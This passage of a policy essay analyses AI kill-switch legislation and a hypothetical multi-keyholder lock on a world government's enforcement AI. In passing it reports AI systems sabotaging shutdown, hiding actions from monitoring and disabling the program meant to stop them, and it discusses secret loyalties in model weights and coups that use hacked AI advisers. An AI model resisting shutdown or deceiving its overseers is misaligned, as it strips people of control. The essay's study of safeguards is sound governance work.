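The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These thresholds would exempt most prescription software, although a program built on a covered model would still stop when the model did. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that officials would get no direct access to a company's servers. An emergency order would go through these steps:

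1. The homeland security secretary consults the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The secretary orders a proportionate response, such as suspending some accounts or shutting the model down.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, tells users where it can, and preserves the model weights and operating records. This last duty stops a company from using the shutdown to destroy evidence.
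4. The company confirms that it has complied, and officials check by audit or inspection.
5. The company may ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a company that barely met the bill's $500 million revenue threshold could owe all of that revenue after 25 days. The secretary must report to Congress on each order, but Congress gets no vote. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test a company could pass to restart its model, so a shutdown would last until the secretary lifted it or the court overturned it.

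A covered incident could be unintended behaviour by an AI system that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. It could also be sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, an AI system hiding its actions from monitoring, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents during structured testing do not count. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

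The bill's definitions were plainly written with runaway AI in mind, and they fit enforcement AI badly. If the president's staff told the tax authority's AI system to audit opposition donors and it did so, that would probably not be a covered incident, because the operator intended the result. If the system refused, the refusal might count, because one of the bill's examples of lost control is a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes context. Lawyers could reply that the developer had intended the refusal, but the secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would decide first, and the system would be off during the dispute.

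### Objections and the case for outside testing

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that the push for kill switches leaves it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. All three are unclear in Newsom's order, which so far only calls for agencies to study the problem. The Lieu-Moran bill is clear about who gives the shutdown order but less clear about when, since much depends on how a secretary interprets "loss of control".

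Identifying everything the switch would shut off is partly an engineering problem. Világgazdaság notes that a modern AI system may run as many copies in several data centres, some outside the developer's control. A company could therefore comply with an order in good faith and still miss a copy. In some experiments, AI systems also altered or disabled the program meant to stop them so they could finish a task.

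Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a federal switch would help. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the power was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion quickly. He also expects companies to do only the minimum that the rules require, which would give a "false baseline of safety". *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues instead that governments as well as companies should hold switches, because a regulator would otherwise have no infrastructure for stopping several companies at once.

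Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that most large AI laboratories can already "pull the plug", but that society might want to require a switch and have a third party verify it, according to Business Standard. That would meet part of Thierer's objection. An independent tester could, without warning, have the company stop part of its service and check that every copy of the model in that part shut down. The Lieu-Moran bill requires officials to check compliance after an emergency order, so a faulty switch might not be discovered until it was needed. Robert McNamara's mistaken belief about the Minuteman locks is a reason to test earlier.

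Clark has an interest in the details of such a rule because his company would be subject to it. A test can show that the switch works, but it cannot determine who should control the switch or prevent a secretary from using it for a bad reason.

### Why starting and stopping need different thresholds

It makes sense to require consent from several keyholders to start a dangerous system, because a wrongful refusal usually causes delay, while a wrongful agreement may cause permanent harm. In an emergency, delay is the greater danger, because every extra signature needed to stop the system gives it more time to do damage.

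The discussion of split keys illustrates the trade-off with invented figures for five keyholders. If any one of them can stop the system, someone will almost always be available to do so, but there is a 23 per cent chance in a given year that a corrupt keyholder could stop it wrongly. If stopping it takes three, a wrongful stop becomes very unlikely, but the chance that too few keyholders are available rises to nearly 1 per cent. The right choice depends on what the system does, since a tax authority can cope with a wrongful stop much more easily than an ambulance service can.

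A low threshold for stopping the system also undermines the threshold for starting it. Suppose any three of the five keyholders can start the system and any one can stop it. Either of the two who lost the vote can then switch it off, so the system runs only while all five accept it. In general, if any *k* of *n* keyholders can stop the system, at least *n* − *k* + 1 must accept it for it to keep running. With five keyholders and a stop threshold of two, four must accept it, although only three are needed to start it.

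Raising the stop threshold to three would make the two rules consistent but would slow an emergency stop. A better solution is to make the quick stop temporary. For example, one keyholder could halt the system for 72 hours, after which it would stay off only if two others agreed. The rules would also have to prevent the same keyholder from stopping it again on the same grounds. Similarly, in the Minuteman force, one crew can inhibit a lone launch vote, but several voting crews can override that inhibition.

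### How a stop power can be abused

The Lieu-Moran bill would let the secretary name individual accounts or users for suspension, including those judged to pose a risk of breaking the law or the model's terms of service. An order has to follow a covered incident and be proportionate to it, which is some protection. But after a real incident in the weeks before an election, an official could claim that an opposition campaign's accounts were part of the danger, and the campaign would lose its AI tools at once. The bill gives the right of appeal to the company, not to the users, and a company that wanted government contracts might not appeal.

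A wider shutdown could do similar damage without naming anyone. If journalists and the courts relied on one company's model and the police on another's, a single order shutting down the first model would leave only the police with working AI. The executive could gain this advantage without any new surveillance powers.

Leaving the switch with companies, as Kennedy proposes, would keep it away from officials who might use it against their critics. But a company could then shut down a public service during a billing dispute, or keep a profitable model running when it should be shut down. Whoever held the switch, it would be a target for hackers, as Nvidia warned about off-switches in chips.

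An expiry date on emergency orders would limit several of these abuses. If an order lapsed after seven days unless a judge renewed it, the secretary could still act immediately, but would soon have to show evidence to someone the president could not dismiss. Under the bill as introduced, the company has to go to court to end the shutdown, and its model stays off while the case is pending.

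## An arrangement for dividing control of a government's enforcement AI

An emergency off-switch lets someone stop an AI system, but it does not divide control over what the system does while it runs. A fuller arrangement would also cover the system's weights, its instructions, its largest operations and the people who hold the keys. The government described here is hypothetical, and its thresholds and time limits are illustrative.

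### A government with no rival

Suppose one government, the Federation, rules the whole world. It has an elected president, a legislature, courts and 40 provinces. Copies of a single AI model do nearly all its enforcement work. Some search camera footage and phone records, some operate policing machines, and others issue travel permits, pay pensions and impose fines. The Federation still employs engineers and judges but no longer has human police.

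The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". The agency could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI system, as long as it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton is the hardest setting for an internal check, because nobody outside can help. Forethought points out that if plotters seize only one state, other states may be able to stop them from making their rule permanent. The Federation's dissidents have no foreign country to flee to, and an AI supplier that refuses the president's terms has no other government to sell to.

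The Federation has no enemy that could attack while the system is off, so it can accept stricter locks than a state that fears invasion. But accidents and disasters still make some of the system's work urgent.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, would rather prevent such a government from arising. They argue that political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there had to be a single ruler. They also think the United States Constitution was meant to avoid tyranny rather than to produce the best possible government. That seems a sensible standard for the Federation's locks too, which should prevent the worst uses of its AI even if they make ordinary government slower.

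### Five keyholders and six kinds of decision

Five bodies each choose one keyholder:

- the judges of the highest court;
- the governing majority in the legislature;
- the opposition parties in the legislature;
- the provincial governments;
- the board of a technical inspectorate, which has its own laboratory.

The president proposes changes and operations but holds no key. If he had one, he would need only two other keyholders to approve his own proposals under a 3-of-5 rule. The choice of these five bodies is political rather than technical. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) that people should decide democratically how much weight each group gets in controlling AI, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

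| Decision | Keyholders | Threshold | Default state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model weights | All five | 4 of 5 | The approved version keeps running |
| Changing the standing instructions | All five | 3 of 5 | The last approved text stays in force |
| Authorising a mass operation (a search, detention or penalty affecting more than 1,000 people) | All five | 3 of 5, for seven days at a time; the court's holder can cancel | The operation does not start, or it ends when consent runs out |
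| Emergency shutdown | All five | 1 of 5 for 72 hours; 3 of 5 to extend it | The system resumes after 72 hours |
| Maintenance | One engineer from the supplier and one from the inspectorate | 2 of 2; changes to the lock itself need 4 of the 5 keyholders | The repair waits; if the lock has failed, the system falls back to limited operation |
| Replacing a keyholder | The body that chose the holder, and the other four holders | The body nominates someone and 3 of the other 4 accept | The current holder's key stays valid |

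In limited operation, which also applies during a shutdown, ambulances and pensions continue, policing machines stand still, and the administrative agents impose no penalties.

New weights need four consents because one update could remove every refusal the developers had trained into the model. Updates are rarely urgent, so a delay caused by disagreement does little harm unless the old version has a dangerous flaw. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson says much of the security work on weights aims to stop people copying them, whereas someone planning to seize power needs to edit them. He suggests storing a copy of each version securely so that investigators could test it years later with better methods. In the Federation, the court could keep that copy in encrypted form, so a developer who had hidden something in the weights could not destroy the evidence.

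Standing instructions change more often, perhaps every week, and the Federation can quickly restore the old text, so three consents seem enough at first sight.

The rule for mass operations adapts Forethought's advice on military AI. Forethought suggests that several people should have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, that bigger changes of objective should need more people, and that a court might veto unlawful orders. The Federation's keyholders do not approve single arrests or fines, because there would be thousands every day. The court can cancel an operation but does not have to approve it first, so an operation can start even when the court's keyholder cannot be reached.

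A judge's key to a surveillance system is technically possible. Peterson and colleagues describe Thinthread, an experimental monitoring system at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link the target to serious crime. The programme ended shortly before the attacks of September 2001, and Peterson and colleagues report that a similar system without the filtering and encryption eventually replaced it. Such a lock restrains a government only while the government uses the locked system. The Federation would therefore need a law against running unlocked systems, and inspectors who could search for them.

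Under the shutdown rule, one holder can order the temporary stop suggested earlier but cannot prolong it alone. The order must reach every machine. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only a tenth of an automated force if the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. A shutdown that reached nine-tenths of the Federation's policing machines could therefore hand control to whoever commanded the others. One solution is to require each machine to receive a new signed permission every hour, so that a machine that missed the order would soon halt anyway.

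Maintenance needs engineers from two organisations because either one alone could install a way round the lock. Even then, the chips may contain a backdoor added at the factory. Peterson and colleagues suggest running an openly published processor design on reprogrammable chips and arranging it differently on each one, so that a saboteur in the factory could not know what to corrupt. They expect this to reduce performance at least tenfold compared with ordinary chips, and consider that too great a loss for general use. It might be acceptable for the lock, which only has to check a few signatures, but not for the computers that run the model.

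The president has no part in replacing a keyholder. Forethought suggests that appointing or removing the leaders of a centralised AI project could require the legislature's approval. The Federation goes further than requiring this approval, because a legislature that approved all five keyholders could fill every seat with members of one party.

### An urgent operation with two holders out of reach

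A fire at a chemical plant sends chlorine over a city of two million people. The president wants to use phone records to find everyone in the path of the gas and to have policing machines close the roads. This is lawful, but it is a mass operation. The opposition's holder is in surgery, and the provinces' holder is on a flight and can't be reached.

The holders for the court, the majority and the inspectorate can still approve the operation, but all three must agree. If each holder has a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified request, the chance of getting three consents is about 99 per cent when all five holders are available, but 73 per cent when only three are. A 4-of-5 rule would block the operation even if all three approved.

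The lock should count a holder who does not answer as refusing. If it instead lowered the threshold so that two of the three holders could approve, anyone who controlled the telephone network could lower the threshold by cutting a holder's line, as the Soviet plotters cut Gorbachev's in August 1991.

A better solution is for each of the five bodies to name a deputy, in another city, who may use its key when the main keyholder is unavailable. This doubles the number of people a conspirator could bribe or threaten, but each body still has only one vote.

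The holders could also approve an evacuation plan in advance, which one holder could put into effect during a fire. The plan might allow the system to locate people within a marked area for 24 hours, forbid any other use of the data and require its deletion. Like the advance authority that Eisenhower gave his commanders, this gives up some control for speed. The plan's narrow scope limits the damage from a false alarm, since a president who invented a gas leak would learn where people were for a day but could not have the machines arrest them.

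### A president who dismisses two holders

A year later the president declares an emergency, dismisses the holders for the provinces and the inspectorate, and replaces them with two loyalists. If the lock accepts their keys, he has two consents and needs only one more to change the standing instructions. He would probably ask the majority's holder, who belongs to his party.

Before the dismissals, the president had to persuade three people. Now he needs only one of the three remaining holders, so all three must refuse every request he makes to stop him. If each has a 20 per cent chance of giving in (an invented figure), independently of the others, his chance of success rises from about 6 per cent before the dismissals to 49 per cent after them. Under a 4-of-5 rule he would still need two of the three to consent, and his chance would be about 10 per cent.

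The president could avoid the court's check by changing the instructions. Suppose he adds a sentence that makes attending an unlicensed gathering a reason to suspend someone's travel permit. The administrative agents then apply it to one person at a time, thousands of times a day. Because no single order affects more than 1,000 people, the president never has to request a mass operation, and the court's holder has nothing to cancel. The definition of a mass operation should therefore cover any new rule likely to affect more than 1,000 people, as well as any single order that does.

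The arrangement should have stopped the president before he reached this point. Under its rules he cannot dismiss a holder, and a new key works only when three of the other four holders accept it. The dismissed holders also still have their keys. But the president commands the policing machines, which could arrest the two holders and seize the devices that store their keys. The standing instructions should therefore forbid the machines to detain keyholders or search their offices without a court order. He could also pressure the engineers to make the lock recognise his appointees, so four keyholders must agree to any change to the lock.

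A weakness of the replacement rule is that each loyalist the president installs makes the next one easier to install. He needs the consent of three genuine holders for the first loyalist, but only two for the second, because the first votes for him, and only one for the third. Fixed terms, and a limit of one replacement a year except after a death, would slow this down. So would the requirement that each body nominate its own holder, because he would first have to win over the provincial governments or the inspectorate's board.

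He might manage that legally. AXRP's interview describes how a head of state can gradually fill the courts and legislature with loyalists and change the law to centralise power, and Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of the whole process. If the president's party won the legislature and most provinces and then took over the inspectorate's board, he would have three friendly holders without dismissing anyone, and the lock would no longer restrain him even though it still worked as designed.

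These results suggest changing the table so that lasting changes to the standing instructions need four consents, as new weights do. Three holders could still approve an urgent change for 72 hours, but they could not renew it. After the dismissals, the president would then need two more consents for any lasting change, though he would still need only one more for a temporary change.

### Forethought's countermeasures

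Besides locks, Forethought recommends distributing decision-making, sharing access to powerful AI, auditing models for hidden loyalties and setting rules for legitimate use.

Distributing decisions could mean giving each province command of its own policing machines. This requires a lock that makes each machine reject orders from other provinces, and provincial commanders whom the president cannot dismiss. The number of commanders matters less than how those outside a plot to seize power respond to it. If 40 provinces have equal forces, four commanders control a tenth of the machines, which Davidson thinks could be enough to seize power if the other 36 do nothing. Those 36 would need to agree in advance to act against an illegal seizure of power.

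Sharing access would give the opposition, the courts and the auditors AI systems as capable as the president's. Forethought wants trusted outsiders to have the same level of access as the head of state, because a president with a far better AI adviser could outmanoeuvre everyone else, but it does not want military capabilities shared widely. In the Federation, sharing depends mostly on laws and budgets. An opposition party with the same model but a thousandth of the president's computing power would not have equal access in practice.

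A secret loyalty is a hidden aim built into a model to serve a particular person while appearing to serve the institution. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked auditors to find it. Auditors who could see the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. The inspectorate therefore needs the training data and the code as well as the finished model. The lock only ensures that the model in use is the one the auditors examined.

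Audits would be especially difficult in the Federation because a single developer builds the model. Forethought warns that if one project is far ahead of the others, outsiders may lack the skill to check its work. The Federation should therefore pay for two developers that do not share code or staff. Davidson told AXRP that each company's AI could audit the other's, and that one company's system could control a robot while the other's could shut the robot down. This would make a secret loyalty much harder to use, unless the president had enough influence to corrupt both companies.

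Forethought's rules for legitimate use include a ban on government AI that serves a party's interests. It also suggests, more speculatively, forbidding autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens and having a human army respond to any human uprising. Everyone in the Federation is a citizen, so this rule would forbid its machines from firing on anyone, and the government would need human forces for armed conflict. A lock could withhold live ammunition from the machines, but people would have to write the rule, interpret it and serve in the army.

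### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Keyholders cannot review the millions of small decisions that the Federation's agents make, so a complementary approach is to build the refusal into the agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose this for AI agents, which they define as systems that do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. According to a critical review, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the proposal draws on the law of agency, which assumes that someone acting for another person still has their own duty to obey the law. Without that duty, an employer could profit from harm by having an employee cause it.

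An article in Lawfare applies the idea to government, proposing that developers train AI agents to refuse actions that violate a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, before an agency uses them for high-stakes work. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen". LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* argues that law is a better standard than morality because it comes from a small number of recognised sources and has established procedures for settling disputes. Refusal also prevents unlawful acts, whereas courts usually hear about them afterwards.

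Prevention matters more if punishment does not work. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that the threat of sanctions would deter AI agents, whose motives may differ greatly from those of people and companies. Agents more capable than humans may also become impossible to disable. The article therefore describes advantages of agents that would obey the law even if nobody could punish them.

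In the Federation, law-following agents would help most against clearly illegal orders, such as one to detain a keyholder without a court order. They would help less against the instruction about travel permits, because if the legislature had given officials wide discretion over permits, an agent might correctly conclude that the order was lawful. A keyholder can refuse a lawful order because it is abusive, but a law-following agent would have no reason to. The agent can, however, check every case. The two safeguards cover different abuses, and law-following still depends on the lock on the weights.

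The arrangement also needs an interpreter of the law. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that an AI system could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. The good-faith condition is meant to stop the judges from seizing power through their rulings. But in practice, the people who train and test the model would decide what counts as good faith. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their account as a first step that leaves many important questions open.

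Daniel Filan, the interviewer, worried instead that a country can follow its laws too closely. The American colonies broke away from Britain illegally, and AI systems that always enforced the law would have stopped them. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of law-following might lock in too much. He added that a government that automates its army decides in advance whose side the army will take in a constitutional crisis, even if no one has considered the question. Filan's worry is more serious in the Federation, because people who live under a bad law there have nowhere else to go. The constitution would have to keep a workable way to change the law, and perhaps a way for a province to leave.

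### What the locks would achieve

The first benefit is that locks would delay a president who wanted to change the system's instructions. Instead of changing them in minutes, he would have to replace or persuade the holders, which could take months or years and may run past an election. Forethought argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance. A lock that a determined president could eventually defeat might still prevent most attempts. Nobody can measure how many such people are opportunists, but the argument is plausible because gradual seizures of power usually begin with small steps that meet little resistance.

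Locks also force a president to find accomplices. He has to tell at least some of the holders what he wants, and any of them can refuse or go to the press. This restores a little of the risk that rulers face when they depend on thousands of soldiers and officials, though five holders are a much weaker check.

Finally, the lock leaves evidence, because each approval carries signatures and the lock can notify all five holders of every request. This could matter a great deal during a coup. Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson told AXRP that military plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. They might capture a radio station, or announce the coup at a meeting of generals and wait for someone to object. Promptly notifying five separate institutions makes this bluff harder, because each would know that the others had not consented. The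 notice helps only if the holders can still reach the public and one another, so they need a communications network that the executive does not run.

### Objections and replies

Critics could reply that whoever appoints the holders or maintains the system can rule through it. The president who wins over three of the five bodies is one example, and a maintenance team that can rewrite the lock is another. Better cryptography would not solve this problem. The best reply is that the arrangement forces the president to capture more institutions, through separate appointments at different times. Peterson and colleagues defend constitutions on similar grounds, preferring a system whose parts conflict to a single system that is supposed to have the right goals. If the Federation's parties, provinces and courts already answered to one leader, the locks would make his rule look more legitimate without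 limiting it.

AI also differs from a bomb in that it runs all the time and people can copy it. Expiring permissions limit how long a single approval lasts. The Federation can limit what a stolen copy could do by putting locks on the things it would need to do harm. Policing machines and the permit and payment databases could reject orders from any model without a valid signature. No such lock would stop the president from using an illegal copy to plan his campaign or analyse data he already had.

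The holders may also depend on the AI system for their facts. When the president asks for an operation because of a chlorine leak, their only source may be the system that needs their permission to act. Forethought describes a coup in which officers hack the AI adviser that most of the army uses and have it tell everyone that the coup has broad support. Separate keys would not help if all five holders received the same false report, as Bybit's signers did. They need their own ways to check the facts, such as telephoning the fire station, and advice from the second developer's system. If there is no time to check, they can consent for a few hours and send someone to look.

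The Federation's holders could cause paralysis, which opponents of divided power have always complained about. An opposition party might refuse every update until it got its way on an unrelated budget. Peterson and colleagues accept that checks and balances make government slower and less efficient, but they think the lower risk of disaster justifies this. Their view is easier to accept if few decisions are locked. With four changes to the weights, 50 to the instructions and 20 mass operations a year, the holders would vote about three times every two weeks. The default states would keep ordinary services running during a deadlock. Long deadlocks would still be dangerous, because voters might come to support a president who promised to abolish the locks.

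The hardest objection to answer is that the arrangement leaves no human crew to refuse orders. A soldier or tax official can object to an unforeseen order at any point while carrying it out, whereas a keyholder can object only to the acts that the designers thought to lock. Law-following agents fill part of this gap, and Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. Both safeguards depend on the model behaving as its developers intended, and a corrupt update could change that behavior.

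A better reply is to deliberately leave some of the work to people. Suppose the law allowed only human officers to run prisons and required one on duty for every 20 prisoners. A president who wanted to lock up 100,000 opponents would need 5,000 officers on duty at any time, or 15,000 over three daily shifts. He would have to recruit them, and any of them could refuse, leak the plans or leave a door open. Human officers would cost far more than machines, so a later government would be tempted to automate the prisons. The Federation could require four keyholders to approve that change as well.
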